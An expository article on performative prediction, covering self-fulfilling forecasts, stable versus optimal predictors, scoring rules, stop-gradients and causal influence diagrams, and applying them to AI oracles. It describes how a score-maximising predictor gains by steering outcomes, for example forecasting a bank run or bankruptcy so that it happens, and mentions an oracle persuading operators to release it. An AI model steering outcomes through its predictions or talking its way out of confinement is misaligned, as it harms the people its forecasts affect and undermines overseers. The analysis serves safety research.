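# Performatively stable and performatively optimal predictors under repeated retraining

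## Predictions that change what they predict

A performative prediction is a prediction whose publication or use changes the probability of the thing it predicts. In the usual example, a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant has a high risk of default, so the bank charges a high interest rate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, which makes the applicant more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the study of the subject in machine learning, opens with this case. Its other examples are traffic forecasts, which shift traffic; crime forecasts, which shift the police patrols that deter crime; and stock forecasts, which shift trading and hence prices.

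A prediction can make the outcome it predicts more or less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives an example of each from hospitals. One model estimates the chance that a patient will die, and a high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. The other estimates the chance that a discharged patient will be readmitted within weeks, and a high estimate triggers follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. These deaths make the first model look more accurate than it is, while the prevented readmissions make the second look less accurate than it is.

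Developers routinely retrain such models on new data, which include outcomes that earlier predictions helped cause. Enough rounds of retraining can produce a model whose predictions come true once published, even though no round rewarded it for changing anything. This matters for AI safety because one long-standing proposal for making powerful AI less dangerous is to build systems that only predict and answer questions.

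### An old worry about social forecasts

Economists met the problem first. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting could not work with the tools of theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that any forecast with enough authority would set off economic activity that would spoil the forecast (recounted in the survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023).

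The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for predictions that make themselves true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932 that becomes insolvent within two days because a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. A prediction about a bank can affect the bank, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Merton was most troubled that the person who spread the rumour could then point to the collapse as proof. He mainly applied the idea to race. White unionists kept Black workers out of unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers, and exclusion left many of those workers with little other work to take. The unionists' observations of strikebreaking were accurate, but their own exclusion of Black workers had caused it.

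Merton mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, revives a 1963 example from the philosopher Buck. An economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and use their land for other things, so the glut does not occur.

### Why a public forecast can still come true

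Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts the same year, showed that a public prediction can be correct even if people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which are not published and affect nothing, from public ones, and looked for conditions under which a public prediction could account for the reaction to it.

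The response function f gives the true probability f(p) of an event once someone has published the prediction p. A prediction is accurate after publication if f(p) = p, and such a prediction is called self-consistent, or a fixed point of f.

Suppose a road has an 80% chance of a jam when the forecast chance is 0%, because everybody takes that road, and a 20% chance when the forecast is 100%, because most people avoid it. If the chance of a jam changes linearly with the forecast p, it is f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. A forecast of 80% then produces a jam only 32% of the time, and a forecast of 32% produces one about 61% of the time. But a forecast of 50% is accurate even after drivers react to it, because f(0.5) = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

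Some forecast p satisfies f(p) = p whenever f is continuous, even if its graph is not a straight line. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1. The difference f(p) − p is therefore zero or positive at p = 0 and zero or negative at p = 1. Since f is continuous, the difference must equal zero at some p between 0 and 1 inclusive, and there f(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present this as an impossible pencil puzzle, in which you draw a square and its rising diagonal, then try to connect the left edge to the right edge without leaving the square, lifting the pencil or touching the diagonal. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the 1954 papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself maps at least one point to itself.

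The argument shows that at least one crossing exists, but not how many there are or whether anyone would like them. Merton's bank plausibly has several. Publishing a 2% chance of collapse might keep depositors calm and the actual risk near 2%, while publishing a 95% chance might start a run that raises the risk to about 95%, so both forecasts could be accurate.

The theorem's real-world scope is disputed. Harel accepts its logic but challenges its assumptions. In a town of ten voters, a candidate's share can only be a multiple of 10%, so the predicted quantity is not continuous. Newspapers round poll figures, and readers round them further. Shoppers treat $39.99 and $40 as different kinds of price, so demand changes abruptly at the round number. People can also invent responses that no model of public reactions included. For example, an engineer who hears that an asteroid will strike in 100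 days may devise a new way to stop it.

The ten-voter objection does not apply if the forecast is of the probability that a candidate wins, since that can take any value however small the town. Thresholds remain a problem. If every driver ignores jam forecasts below 50% and obeys those at or above it, f jumps from 0.8 down to 0.2 at 50% and no forecast is self-consistent. Only a downward jump across the diagonal can have this effect, so the problem is limited to self-defeating predictions, and a crowd whose members have different thresholds will respond more smoothly than any one of them. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a market model with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

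Calculating the fixed point is difficult in practice because a forecaster has to know f, which includes knowing how far the public will believe her. Palacio-Vera (2023) observes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a correct public forecast may therefore exist without any forecaster ever learning what it is. In machine learning, one can get around this by publishing a forecast, seeing what happens and adjusting. How that works depends on how training grades a forecast.

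### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule assigns a score to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is strictly proper if, when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, the true probability gets a higher expected score than any other number. The most common example is the quadratic score, −(x − p)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

If the event has true probability q, the forecast p earns −(1 − p)² with probability q and −p² with probability 1 − q. The expected score is

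−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which reaches its maximum of zero when p = q. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 scores −0.21 on average, while exaggerating to 0.9 or hedging at 0.5 scores −0.25. The rule therefore rewards honest forecasts without anyone having to check the forecaster's motives.

That tidy result needs q to stay put while p varies. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make the condition explicit when they apply the same score to an AI system, and they illustrate what happens without it. In their simulation, an imaginary company's profit is 70% of what it would have been with no forecast, plus 60% of whatever figure the system announces. A company on course for a profit of 6, with an announced forecast of 6, ends up with 7.8. The forecast was exactly right until somebody read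 it. (An announcement of 10.5 would have come true.)

When a prediction is performative, f(p) replaces the fixed q in the formula, and the expected score becomes −(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)). Both terms now contain p. Because the true probability depends on the forecast, an honest forecast is no longer guaranteed to earn the highest expected score.

### The retraining loop

Real models make many predictions at once, from many features of many people, so f(p) must be generalized. Perdomo and colleagues call the general version the distribution map, D(θ). θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when the model with those parameters is deployed. The data include features as well as outcomes, because people may change the features the model uses. For example, a patient who knows that "high-risk" cases get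 extra care may exaggerate the symptoms. D(θ) depends only on the deployed model, so the same model deployed in two different years yields the same distribution. This is a simplification, since borrowers and drivers learn over time.

The response function is this map restricted to a single event, with the prediction itself as the only parameter. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) studies this case and uses closeness to a fixed point as its standard of honesty.

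Most organisations that run predictive models never write down D(θ). When they notice accuracy slipping, they fit a new model to the data collected while the current one was running, deploy it, and repeat the process. Perdomo and colleagues named the idealised version of this process repeated risk minimization, and they remark that people tend to treat retraining as a cat and mouse game.

Suppose a bank lends to a large group of similar applicants, 10% of whom defaulted at its old flat interest rate. It now sets interest rates by a risk score p, and the default rate responds as f(p) = 0.08 + 0.6p (the numbers are again invented). The first model is fitted to the old records and gives everyone a score of 10%. Interest rates go up a little and 14% default. The next model, fitted to those loans under the quadratic score, gives everyone 14%, because the observed frequency scores best on data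 already collected. Interest rates rise again and 16.4% default. Further retraining produces default rates of 17.8%, 18.7% and so on towards 20%. The process settles there because a score of 20% produces a default rate of 20%, so refitting returns the same model.

The procedure never compared a world with more defaults to one with fewer. Each round treated the latest defaults as given and fitted the model to them. The default rate has doubled, yet an auditor who checked the final model against the bank's records would find it perfectly calibrated. The loans made at a score of 20% don't show how borrowers would have fared under a score of 10%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, where nothing a person hears challenges what they already believe.

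The bank's retraining settles because its borrowers react mildly. Each extra point of score adds only 0.6 of a point to defaults. When people react more strongly, a model can keep changing each time it is retrained and never settle.

### Oracles

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions or makes predictions. The proposal responds to a worry that a system good at pursuing goals may come to seek more resources and try to avoid being switched off, even if its designers did not intend this, because both make almost any goal easier to reach. Limiting the system to giving answers should remove much of this danger. According to the abstract of *Thinking inside the box* (2012), an early study of the idea, an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

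The remaining danger comes through the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that even in a flawless box, a very intelligent oracle that gains by getting out could trick or persuade its operators into releasing it. Answers can also do harm without trickery. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) model an oracle whose advice reaches both a defender and an attacker. They prove that in a broad class of games, advice that always lets the defender work out her best strategy also lets a sufficiently capable attacker work out his.

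More recent work relies less on confining the predictor and more on how it is trained. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) aim for a predictor that never develops preferences about the effects of its answers. They propose training it on a fixed dataset, without rewarding or selecting predictors for the effects of deploying their answers, and without letting deployed answers influence later training. They call this consequence-invariant training.

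The bank's procedure meets part of that description. No round rewarded the model for raising defaults, and each fit treated its dataset as fixed. But the datasets came from deployment. An oracle that people consult about prices, elections or epidemics would probably be in the same position as soon as its developers updated it on recent events, because the data would record its effects on the world as ordinary facts. Is a predictor safe if every round of training takes past outcomes as given, and so never rewards it for changing them?

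## Two meanings of a best prediction: stable and optimal

When a bank retrains its model of loan defaults, it picks the model that best fits the latest records, but using that model changes the records that follow. The "best" model could therefore mean the stable one, which best fits the data from its own deployment, or the optimal one, which has the lowest error after each candidate has had its own effect on borrowers. These are often different models, and the optimal one can give predictions that are plainly wrong.

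### Decoupled risk

Perdomo and colleagues separate the two meanings by using one symbol for the model in use and another for the model under evaluation. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on a data point z. The decoupled performative risk is

DPR(θ, θ′) = the average of ℓ(z; θ′) over data z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ is the model in use, which affects the data, and θ′ is the model whose errors we count. In the bank's case, θ sets the interest rates and θ′ is a candidate that analysts test on the resulting loans. (Other papers write the same quantity as Risk(θ′, D(θ)), with the order reversed.)

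A model θ_PS is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that θ_PS produces:

θ_PS minimises DPR(θ_PS, θ′) over all θ′.

A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if it does best when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce:

θ_PO minimises DPR(θ, θ) over all θ.

The performative risk, DPR(θ, θ), is the loss a model incurs in actual use. An optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk, so no stable model can have a lower one. If deployment doesn't affect the data, D(θ) is the same for every θ and both definitions reduce to ordinary best fit.

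Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is a property of a single model, so one can check it by deploying the model, collecting the data, refitting, and seeing whether the same model comes back. Checking optimality requires comparing the model with every alternative, each on the data it would have produced, and nobody has those data.

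### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. A feature X is either 1 or −1. When X = 1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θ, while the actual probability is 1/2 + μ + εθ. Here μ is the part of the bias that doesn't depend on the prediction, and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. When X = −1, the terms added to 1/2 change sign. This swaps heads and tails but leaves the losses the same, so we only need to consider X = 1.

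The loss is the squared error, which is the quadratic score with its sign reversed. A prediction p of an event with true probability q therefore has an expected loss of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Putting in p = 1/2 + θ′ and q = 1/2 + μ + εθ gives

DPR(θ, θ′) = (θ′ − μ − εθ)² + 1/4 − (μ + εθ)².

To find the stable model, hold θ fixed and vary θ′. Only the first term contains θ′, and it is smallest at θ′ = μ + εθ. A stable model is its own best fit, so θ = μ + εθ, and

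θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε).

To find the optimal model, set θ′ = θ first and only then minimise. The squares partly cancel, leaving

DPR(θ, θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

For ε below 1/2 this is a parabola that opens upwards. Its slope, −2μ + 2(1 − 2ε)θ, is zero at

θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε).

The two answers agree only if ε = 0, when predictions have no effect.

Now let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. A model with θ = 0 predicts a 50% chance of heads, but the coin lands heads 70% of the time. The stable model has θ = 0.267 and predicts 76.7%, which matches how often the coin lands heads. The optimal model has θ = 0.4 and predicts 90%, but the coin lands heads only 80% of the time. The following table gives the decoupled risk for all three, with the model in use on the left and the model being evaluated along the top.

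| Model in use | 50% model | 76.7% model | 90% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% model | 0.250 | 0.214 | 0.250 |
| 76.7% model (stable) | 0.250 | 0.179 | 0.197 |
| 90% model (optimal) | 0.250 | 0.161 | 0.170 |

The performative risks, on the diagonal, are 0.250, 0.179 and 0.170. The 90% model has the lowest, even though it overstates the chance of heads by ten percentage points. But in its row, which covers the flips that occur while the 90% model is in use, the 76.7% model would do better, and a model predicting 80% would do better still, at 0.160.

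An analyst who refits after deploying the optimal model will therefore replace it with a worse one. Each round of retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.25θ. Starting from θ = 0, this gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625, 0.2656 and so on, converging to about 0.267, with each round closing three quarters of the remaining gap. Starting from the optimum at 0.4, it gives 0.3, 0.275, 0.269 and converges to the same value. As θ falls from 0.4 to 0.267, the loss in actual use rises from 0.170 to 0.179, even though each refit lowers the loss on the data available at the time.

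### Accuracy and steering

How can a wrong prediction beat a right one? Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts, taking some current model φ as the starting point:

DPR(θ, θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(φ, θ)].

The first part is the new model's loss under current conditions. Reducing it is what people ordinarily mean by learning. The bracket is the change in loss that comes from moving the data, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. Suppose someone replaces the stable coin model with the 90% model. On the existing flips, the loss rises by 0.018, from 0.179 to 0.197, because the new prediction is further from the true frequency of heads, 76.7%. But the new prediction also raises that frequency to 80%, which makes the coin easier to predict. This lowers the loss by 0.027, more than offsetting the increase.

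The same split appears in the derivative of the score, and there it shows what training does. Write S(p, q) for the expected score of a forecast p when the true probability is q. If q is really f(p), a small increase in p changes the score in two ways: directly, because p has moved, and indirectly, because f(p) has moved too. For the quadratic score, the chain rule gives

the derivative of S(p, f(p)) = 2(f(p) − p) + (2p − 1)f′(p).

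The first term, the accuracy term, pushes the forecast toward the true probability. In the second, the steering term, f′(p) is the rate at which the true probability changes with the forecast, and 2p − 1 is what the forecaster gains from that change. A forecaster who has announced 90% gains when the event becomes more likely, and one who has announced 10% gains when it becomes less likely.

For the coin, f′(p) = 0.25. At the stable forecast of 76.7%, the accuracy term is zero but the steering term is 0.53 × 0.25 ≈ 0.13, so the full derivative is positive. The optimum is at 90%, where the accuracy term of −0.2 and the steering term of +0.2 cancel.

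*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* gives the derivative of the expected score for any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. Let G(p) = S(p, p) be the expected score of an accurate forecast of p, and let g be the slope of G. For a yes-or-no event, the derivative is g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p). The first term is zero at a self-consistent forecast, so such a forecast can be optimal (unless it is 0 or 1) only if the second term is also zero. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions about f, this almost never happens.

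The stable forecast can also be the optimal one, as in the traffic example with f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. That forecast is self-consistent at 50%, which is where 2p − 1 = 0, but the two coincide only because the numbers happen to be symmetrical.

Retraining took the lender whose default rate responds as f(p) = 0.08 + 0.6p to a score of 20%, with 20% of borrowers defaulting. The derivative of the expected loss is 0.44 − 0.4p, which is positive for every p from 0 to 1, so the optimal score is 0%. At that score, 8% of borrowers default and the expected loss is 0.08, half the 0.16 at the stable point. Steering would help the borrowers here, but only because rare defaults are easy to predict. Near-universal default would also be easy to predict, but with these numbers no score can push the default rate above 68%.

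A stop-gradient is an instruction in training code to use a quantity's value but treat its derivative as zero. Applying it to f(p) does not change the score's value, but it removes the steering term from the derivative, so only the accuracy term, g′(p)(f(p) − p), remains. Where g′(p) is positive, as it is for the quadratic score, this term is zero only at self-consistent forecasts. No ordinary function leaves every number unchanged and has a slope of zero everywhere, so the stop-gradient is only notation. TensorFlow and PyTorch both have a command for it.

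Ordinary training on recorded outcomes has the same effect without any special command. Suppose the forecast p is 90%. After the flip, the record holds a 1 for heads or a 0 for tails, but no information about how the forecast affected the outcome. The score for this flip is −(p − y)², where y is the recorded number, and its derivative with respect to p is 2(y − p). That is +0.2 after heads and −1.8 after tails. With heads 80% of the time, the average is 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.2, which is the accuracy term alone. Training therefore lowers the forecast from 90%, even though 90% gets the highest score.

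Treutlein and Hudson suggest in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that a stop-gradient could also arise in how an AI system reasons, even if there is none in the code. If developers train the system on historical records, which its answers cannot have changed, it may learn an accurate picture of the world and how to match its forecasts to that picture. It may never learn to choose forecasts for their effects, since doing so would not have improved its score in training. They also warn that a trained model may pursue some other objective when it meets new questions.

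### Why stable forecasts are self-consistent

A single forecast p* is stable if it maximises S(p, f(p*)) over p, with the true probability held at f(p*). If the score is strictly proper, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones.

Suppose first that p* is self-consistent, so f(p*) = p*. Then the true probability is p*. Forecasting the true probability maximizes the expected value of a proper score, so no other forecast does better and p* is stable.

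Now suppose p* is stable. Then p* earns the highest expected score when the true probability is f(p*). Under a strictly proper score, only the forecast f(p*) does that, so p* = f(p*).

The proof holds however people react to the forecast, even if f is not continuous. It does require a strictly proper score, because if the score were the same whatever the forecast, every forecast would be stable. It also requires that the forecaster can announce any probability, which real models often can't. Suppose a bank's model has to predict the same default rate for a whole group of applicants, and when it predicts 20%, half of them default at a rate of 10% and half at a rate of 30%. The 20% prediction is then stable, since it is the best single number for those loans, but it is wrong for both halves.

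If no forecast is self-consistent, as with the drivers who all switch routes at the same threshold, then no forecast is stable. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised example in which policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. Many cases occur exactly when there is no distancing, so every forecast is wrong.

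There is still an optimal forecast, which is exactly 50%. Forecasts of 50% or lower lead to a wave of infections, so their expected loss is (1 − p)², which is smallest at 50%, where it is 0.25. Higher forecasts prevent the wave, so their loss is p², which is always above 0.25. The optimal forecast therefore makes a wave certain, while a forecast of 51% would prevent it at a loss of about 0.26.

Researchers disagree about which kind of prediction is preferable. Kehrenberg and colleagues regard the optimal model as typically more desirable because it has the lowest loss. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* prefers stable forecasts because readers can rely on the number. Much of the disagreement is about what the loss represents. If it is money a company loses through bad predictions, then steering outcomes to reduce it saves the company money, possibly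 at other people's expense. If the score is only meant to elicit true answers from an oracle, then an oracle that raises its score by announcing 90% when the chance is 80% defeats that purpose.

### Moving together or moving first

Game theory has a name for each kind of prediction. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* describes an "oracle game" in which one player chooses a forecast p and the other chooses a probability q. The first player's payoff is S(p, q), so she wants p to match q. The second player's payoff is S(q, f(p)), so he wants q to match f(p), the true probability given the forecast. Treutlein and Hudson suggest thinking of the players as two parts of one oracle, one that issues predictions and one that updates the oracle's beliefs about the world.

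If the players move at the same time, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. The second player's best reply to p is q = f(p), and the first player's best reply to q is p = q. Together these require p = f(p), so the equilibria are exactly the stable forecasts. If the players instead take turns giving their best replies, the process is repeated retraining.

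If the first player instead moves first and cannot take her move back, she knows that the second player will answer any p with f(p), so she chooses the p that maximises S(p, f(p)). This is the optimal forecast. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, with a leader and a follower. Perdomo and colleagues point out that lending can have this structure. The bank publishes its classifier, applicants then adjust whatever features they can, and the bank does best if it accounts for those adjustments when choosing the classifier.

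The leader's advantage depends on committing to her forecast. In the coin example, a leader who announces 90% gets the reply 80%. If she could then revise her forecast, she would change it to 80%, and the reply would become 77.5%. Further revisions would bring both the forecast and the reply back to 76.7%. The optimal forecast therefore requires a commitment that a predictor never makes if it keeps correcting itself against the latest outcomes.

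### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Philosophers arrived at the same distinction by asking what makes a belief rational. According to accuracy-first epistemology, accuracy is the basic good that beliefs can have, and the rules of rational belief are good ways to achieve it. The theory works with credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Early versions considered only cases in which adopting a credence doesn't affect whether the proposition is true.

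In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves dropped that restriction. Konek and Levinstein retell her most troublesome case in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2017). Emily is walking in a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2.

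If Emily trusts her eyes and sets x = 1, each of the ten comes out with probability 1/2, and her best credence in each is 1/2. If she manages to set x = 0, all ten will come out, and she can be certain that they will. A common measure of inaccuracy is the average squared distance between credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. By that measure, her expected inaccuracy is 2.5/11, or about 0.23, if she trusts her eyes, and 1/11, or about 0.09, if she denies that the child is there. So a theory on which she should be as accurate as possible seems to imply that she should disbelieve what she plainly sees.

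The result depends partly on the measure of accuracy. *Accuracy and the Imps*, another reply to Greaves, starts from the same squared measure and then relaxes that assumption. But Konek and Levinstein note that changing the measure doesn't remove the problem, because for any measure someone can construct a case in which taking the bribe improves accuracy by that measure.

Their own answer is that adopting a belief should be evaluated differently from having it. Adopting a belief is an act, and like any other act it is good to the extent that it causes good results. Having the belief is a state, which is good to the extent that it fits the world as it is. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective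 writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the notes. Beliefs are like the notes, so on this view Emily's act of denying the child gets her more accuracy, but the resulting state is irrational.

This corresponds closely to decoupled risk. Once Emily has taken the bribe, all eleven children are outside, and she knows that a credence of 1 in each would fit the world better than her own credences do. But if she switched to those credences, each of the other ten would come out with probability only 1/2, and she would be less accurate than before. Similarly, a different model best fits the flips that the 90% coin model produces, but switching to that model would raise the loss. Emily's stable option is to believe what she sees and have a credence of 1/2 in each of the other children.

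*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* makes the connection with Greaves explicit. One of the theories she considers, a "deliberational" form of causal decision theory, would select the Nash equilibria of the oracle game. An evidential theory, which rates a belief by what one should expect given that one holds it, would select the optimal forecast. The paper also notes that Greaves's examples of knowingly adopting false beliefs need several propositions, as when Emily gives up one accurate belief to gain ten. In the coin example, the highest-scoring forecast is false even though there is only one proposition.

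Konek and Levinstein's argument concerns what a person ought to believe, so a developer cannot use it to work out which forecasts a given training procedure will produce. A procedure that rewards a predictor for its score after deployment will favour the 90% forecast, even if it would be irrational for anyone to believe it.

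## The incentive to steer in a predictor that maximises its score

A predictor has a control incentive over an outcome if it could raise its own training score by changing that outcome. A forecaster that maximises its score on the biased coin has one, since pushing the coin towards heads makes a 90% forecast score better. A model fitted to old flips has none, because its predictions can't change flips that have already happened. The scoring formula is the same in both cases, but the outcomes in it come from different sources.

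### Two diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a set of boxes joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one box directly affects the next. One box is a decision, one is the score, and the others are facts about the world. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out which things a system that maximises its score would benefit from influencing.

Under their criterion, a diagram permits a control incentive over X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision to X and on from X to the score. "Permits" means that some choices of numbers produce the incentive, though others may not. The traffic forecast has such a chain, from forecast to jam to score, but no incentive. Its best-scoring forecast is 50%, which earns −0.25 whether or not a jam occurs, so the forecaster gains nothing by causing or preventing one.

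The definition behind the criterion compares the best-scoring forecast's score on the outcomes it produces with its score on the outcomes that a different forecast would have produced. If the scores differ, control over the outcome has value to the forecaster. Decoupled risk makes the same comparison, and the 90% coin forecast had a higher loss on the flips that a 50% forecast produced than on the flips it produced itself.

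*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) models a system that predicts share prices and is scored after traders have reacted. In its diagram, arrows run from the forecast to the outcome and from both to the score. If traders trust the system enough, a forecast that a company's shares will soon be worthless could bankrupt the company, and the system would then receive the maximum score.

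The other diagram has no arrow from the forecast to the outcome used to score it. The score depends on both the forecast and the recorded outcomes, but the forecast can't change outcomes that were recorded before the model was fitted. Ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce recorded answers, has this structure. Once deployed, the model may affect many new outcomes, but those don't affect the score.

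The records used in repeated retraining contain the effects of earlier forecasts, but those forecasts came from the old model. The choice of a new model in each round therefore doesn't affect the outcomes used to score it. If developers instead deployed each candidate for a month and kept the one with the best score, each candidate could affect the outcomes used to score it, even with the same formula and the same kind of data.

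A control incentive comes from how a predictor is trained, so nobody can detect it by inspecting a prediction. A 90% forecast that comes true may come from a model that developers refitted until it stopped changing, or from one trained to pick forecasts whose announcement leads to a high score. Readers see the same number and react the same way in both cases, with the same outcome.

Removing the incentive to steer means changing the set-up. Everitt, Carey and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts change users' opinions, which affect what they click. More emotional users may be easier to predict, so the system could gain by provoking them. The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model trained on the user's original tastes, so that changing the user's opinions would earn nothing.

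These diagrams contain no magnitudes, so a negligible incentive and an overwhelming one look the same. Calculating how much steering would raise the score requires a particular response function. The diagrams also describe an ideal maximiser that understands its own situation, and some learning methods come much closer to this ideal than others.

### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

The main example in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* is a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the forecast p when deciding whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

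f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so these three forecasts are self-consistent and no others are.

The paper's quadratic score is equivalent to 1 − 2(x − p)², where p is the forecast probability of a run and x is 1 if there is a run and 0 if not. This is the earlier score, −(x − p)², doubled, plus 1, so it ranks forecasts the same way.

| Forecast | True chance of a run | Expected score |
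|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The forecast with the best score is that a run is certain, although the probability of a run given that forecast is f(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946. It scores better than the accurate forecast of 90% because it makes the bank much more predictable with only a small loss of accuracy. The unpredictable part of the loss, f(1 − f), falls from 0.090 to 0.051, while the squared error rises from zero to 0.003.

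The tie at 0.82 is arguably more disturbing, because the score would give a forecaster choosing between the accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% no reason to prefer the one under which the bank probably survives.

The incentive to steer remains under the logarithmic score, the usual training objective for language models, even though it punishes false certainty more harshly than the quadratic score does. If the forecast probability of a run is p, the score is ln p if the run happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, so a forecaster that announces certainty and is wrong loses infinitely many points. The forecast with the highest expected score is about 97%, which makes the true chance of a run about 94%. The forecaster therefore hedges slightly, but the bank is still very likely to fail.

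Suppose the newspaper retrains its model instead of maximising its score. It covers many similar banks, and each new model predicts the frequency of runs that followed the last forecast, so each round turns p into f(p). A first forecast of 50% leads to 47.6%, 44.6%, 41.0% and 36.7%, reaches 11.6% after ten rounds, and converges to 10%. A first forecast of 70% leads to 71.8%, 73.8% and 75.9%, and converges to 90%. Forecasts converge to 10% from any start below 60% and to 90% from any start above it. Retraining therefore moves even the score-maximising forecast of 100% down to 94.6%, 92.6% and 91.5%, converging to 90%.

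A forecast of exactly 60% would stay there under retraining, but the slope of f at that point is 1.225, so each round enlarges any small deviation by about 22.5%. At 10% and 90%, the slopes are 0.4 and 0.64, so small deviations shrink.

Starting at 55% separates the two procedures nicely. Retraining lowers the forecast to 53.8% and eventually to 10%. A forecaster that climbs its own score in small steps, counting its effect on the bank, goes up from 55% and doesn't stop until it reaches 100%. (If it starts at 10% it goes down to about 3% and gets stuck there, because the score is lower in between.)

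None of this makes retraining kind to depositors. From 70% it also ends with a bank that will very probably fail.

### How far off the best-scoring forecast is

The problem can arise even when there is only one accurate forecast, rather than three. The paper proves that for any strictly proper score, some response functions have a single self-consistent forecast that is not the best-scoring one. This can happen when the event's probability stays very close to the forecast. For example, if f(p) = 0.95p + 0.03, only a forecast of 60% is self-consistent, and it scores 0.52. A forecast of 100% makes the event 98% likely and scores 0.96.

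The earlier remark that self-consistent forecasts are almost never optimal rests on a second theorem. If f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, then with probability one no self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 scores best. This shows only that exact agreement is rare, and the error could be tiny or large.

The size of the error comes from the derivative of the score. At a best-scoring forecast between 0 and 1, the accuracy term and the steering term cancel. For the quadratic score this gives

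p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 1/2).

Since p is at most 1/2 away from the middle, the error is at most half the slope of f. If raising the forecast by ten points raises the true probability by two, the slope is 0.2 and the best-scoring forecast can be up to ten points wrong. The coin has a slope of 0.25 and a best forecast of 90%, so the formula gives the same ten-point error as before, 0.25 × 0.4. The logarithmic score has a smaller maximum error, about 0.22 times the slope.

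If the slope never exceeds some L below 1, the distance to the self-consistent forecast is also bounded, by the error divided by 1 − L. The coin's ten-point error divided by 0.75 gives 13.3 points, exactly the gap between 90% and 76.7%. The bound becomes useless as L approaches 1, and the 60% example above, with its slope of 0.95, shows that the distance can then really be much larger than the error.

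The paper's simulations give a rough idea of whether the errors are large in typical cases or only in the worst ones. For yes-or-no events with straight-line response functions, the worst error matched the bound for slopes up to 0.5. It fell for steeper slopes because forecasts can't go below 0% or above 100%, and because every forecast is nearly correct when the event's probability closely follows the forecast.

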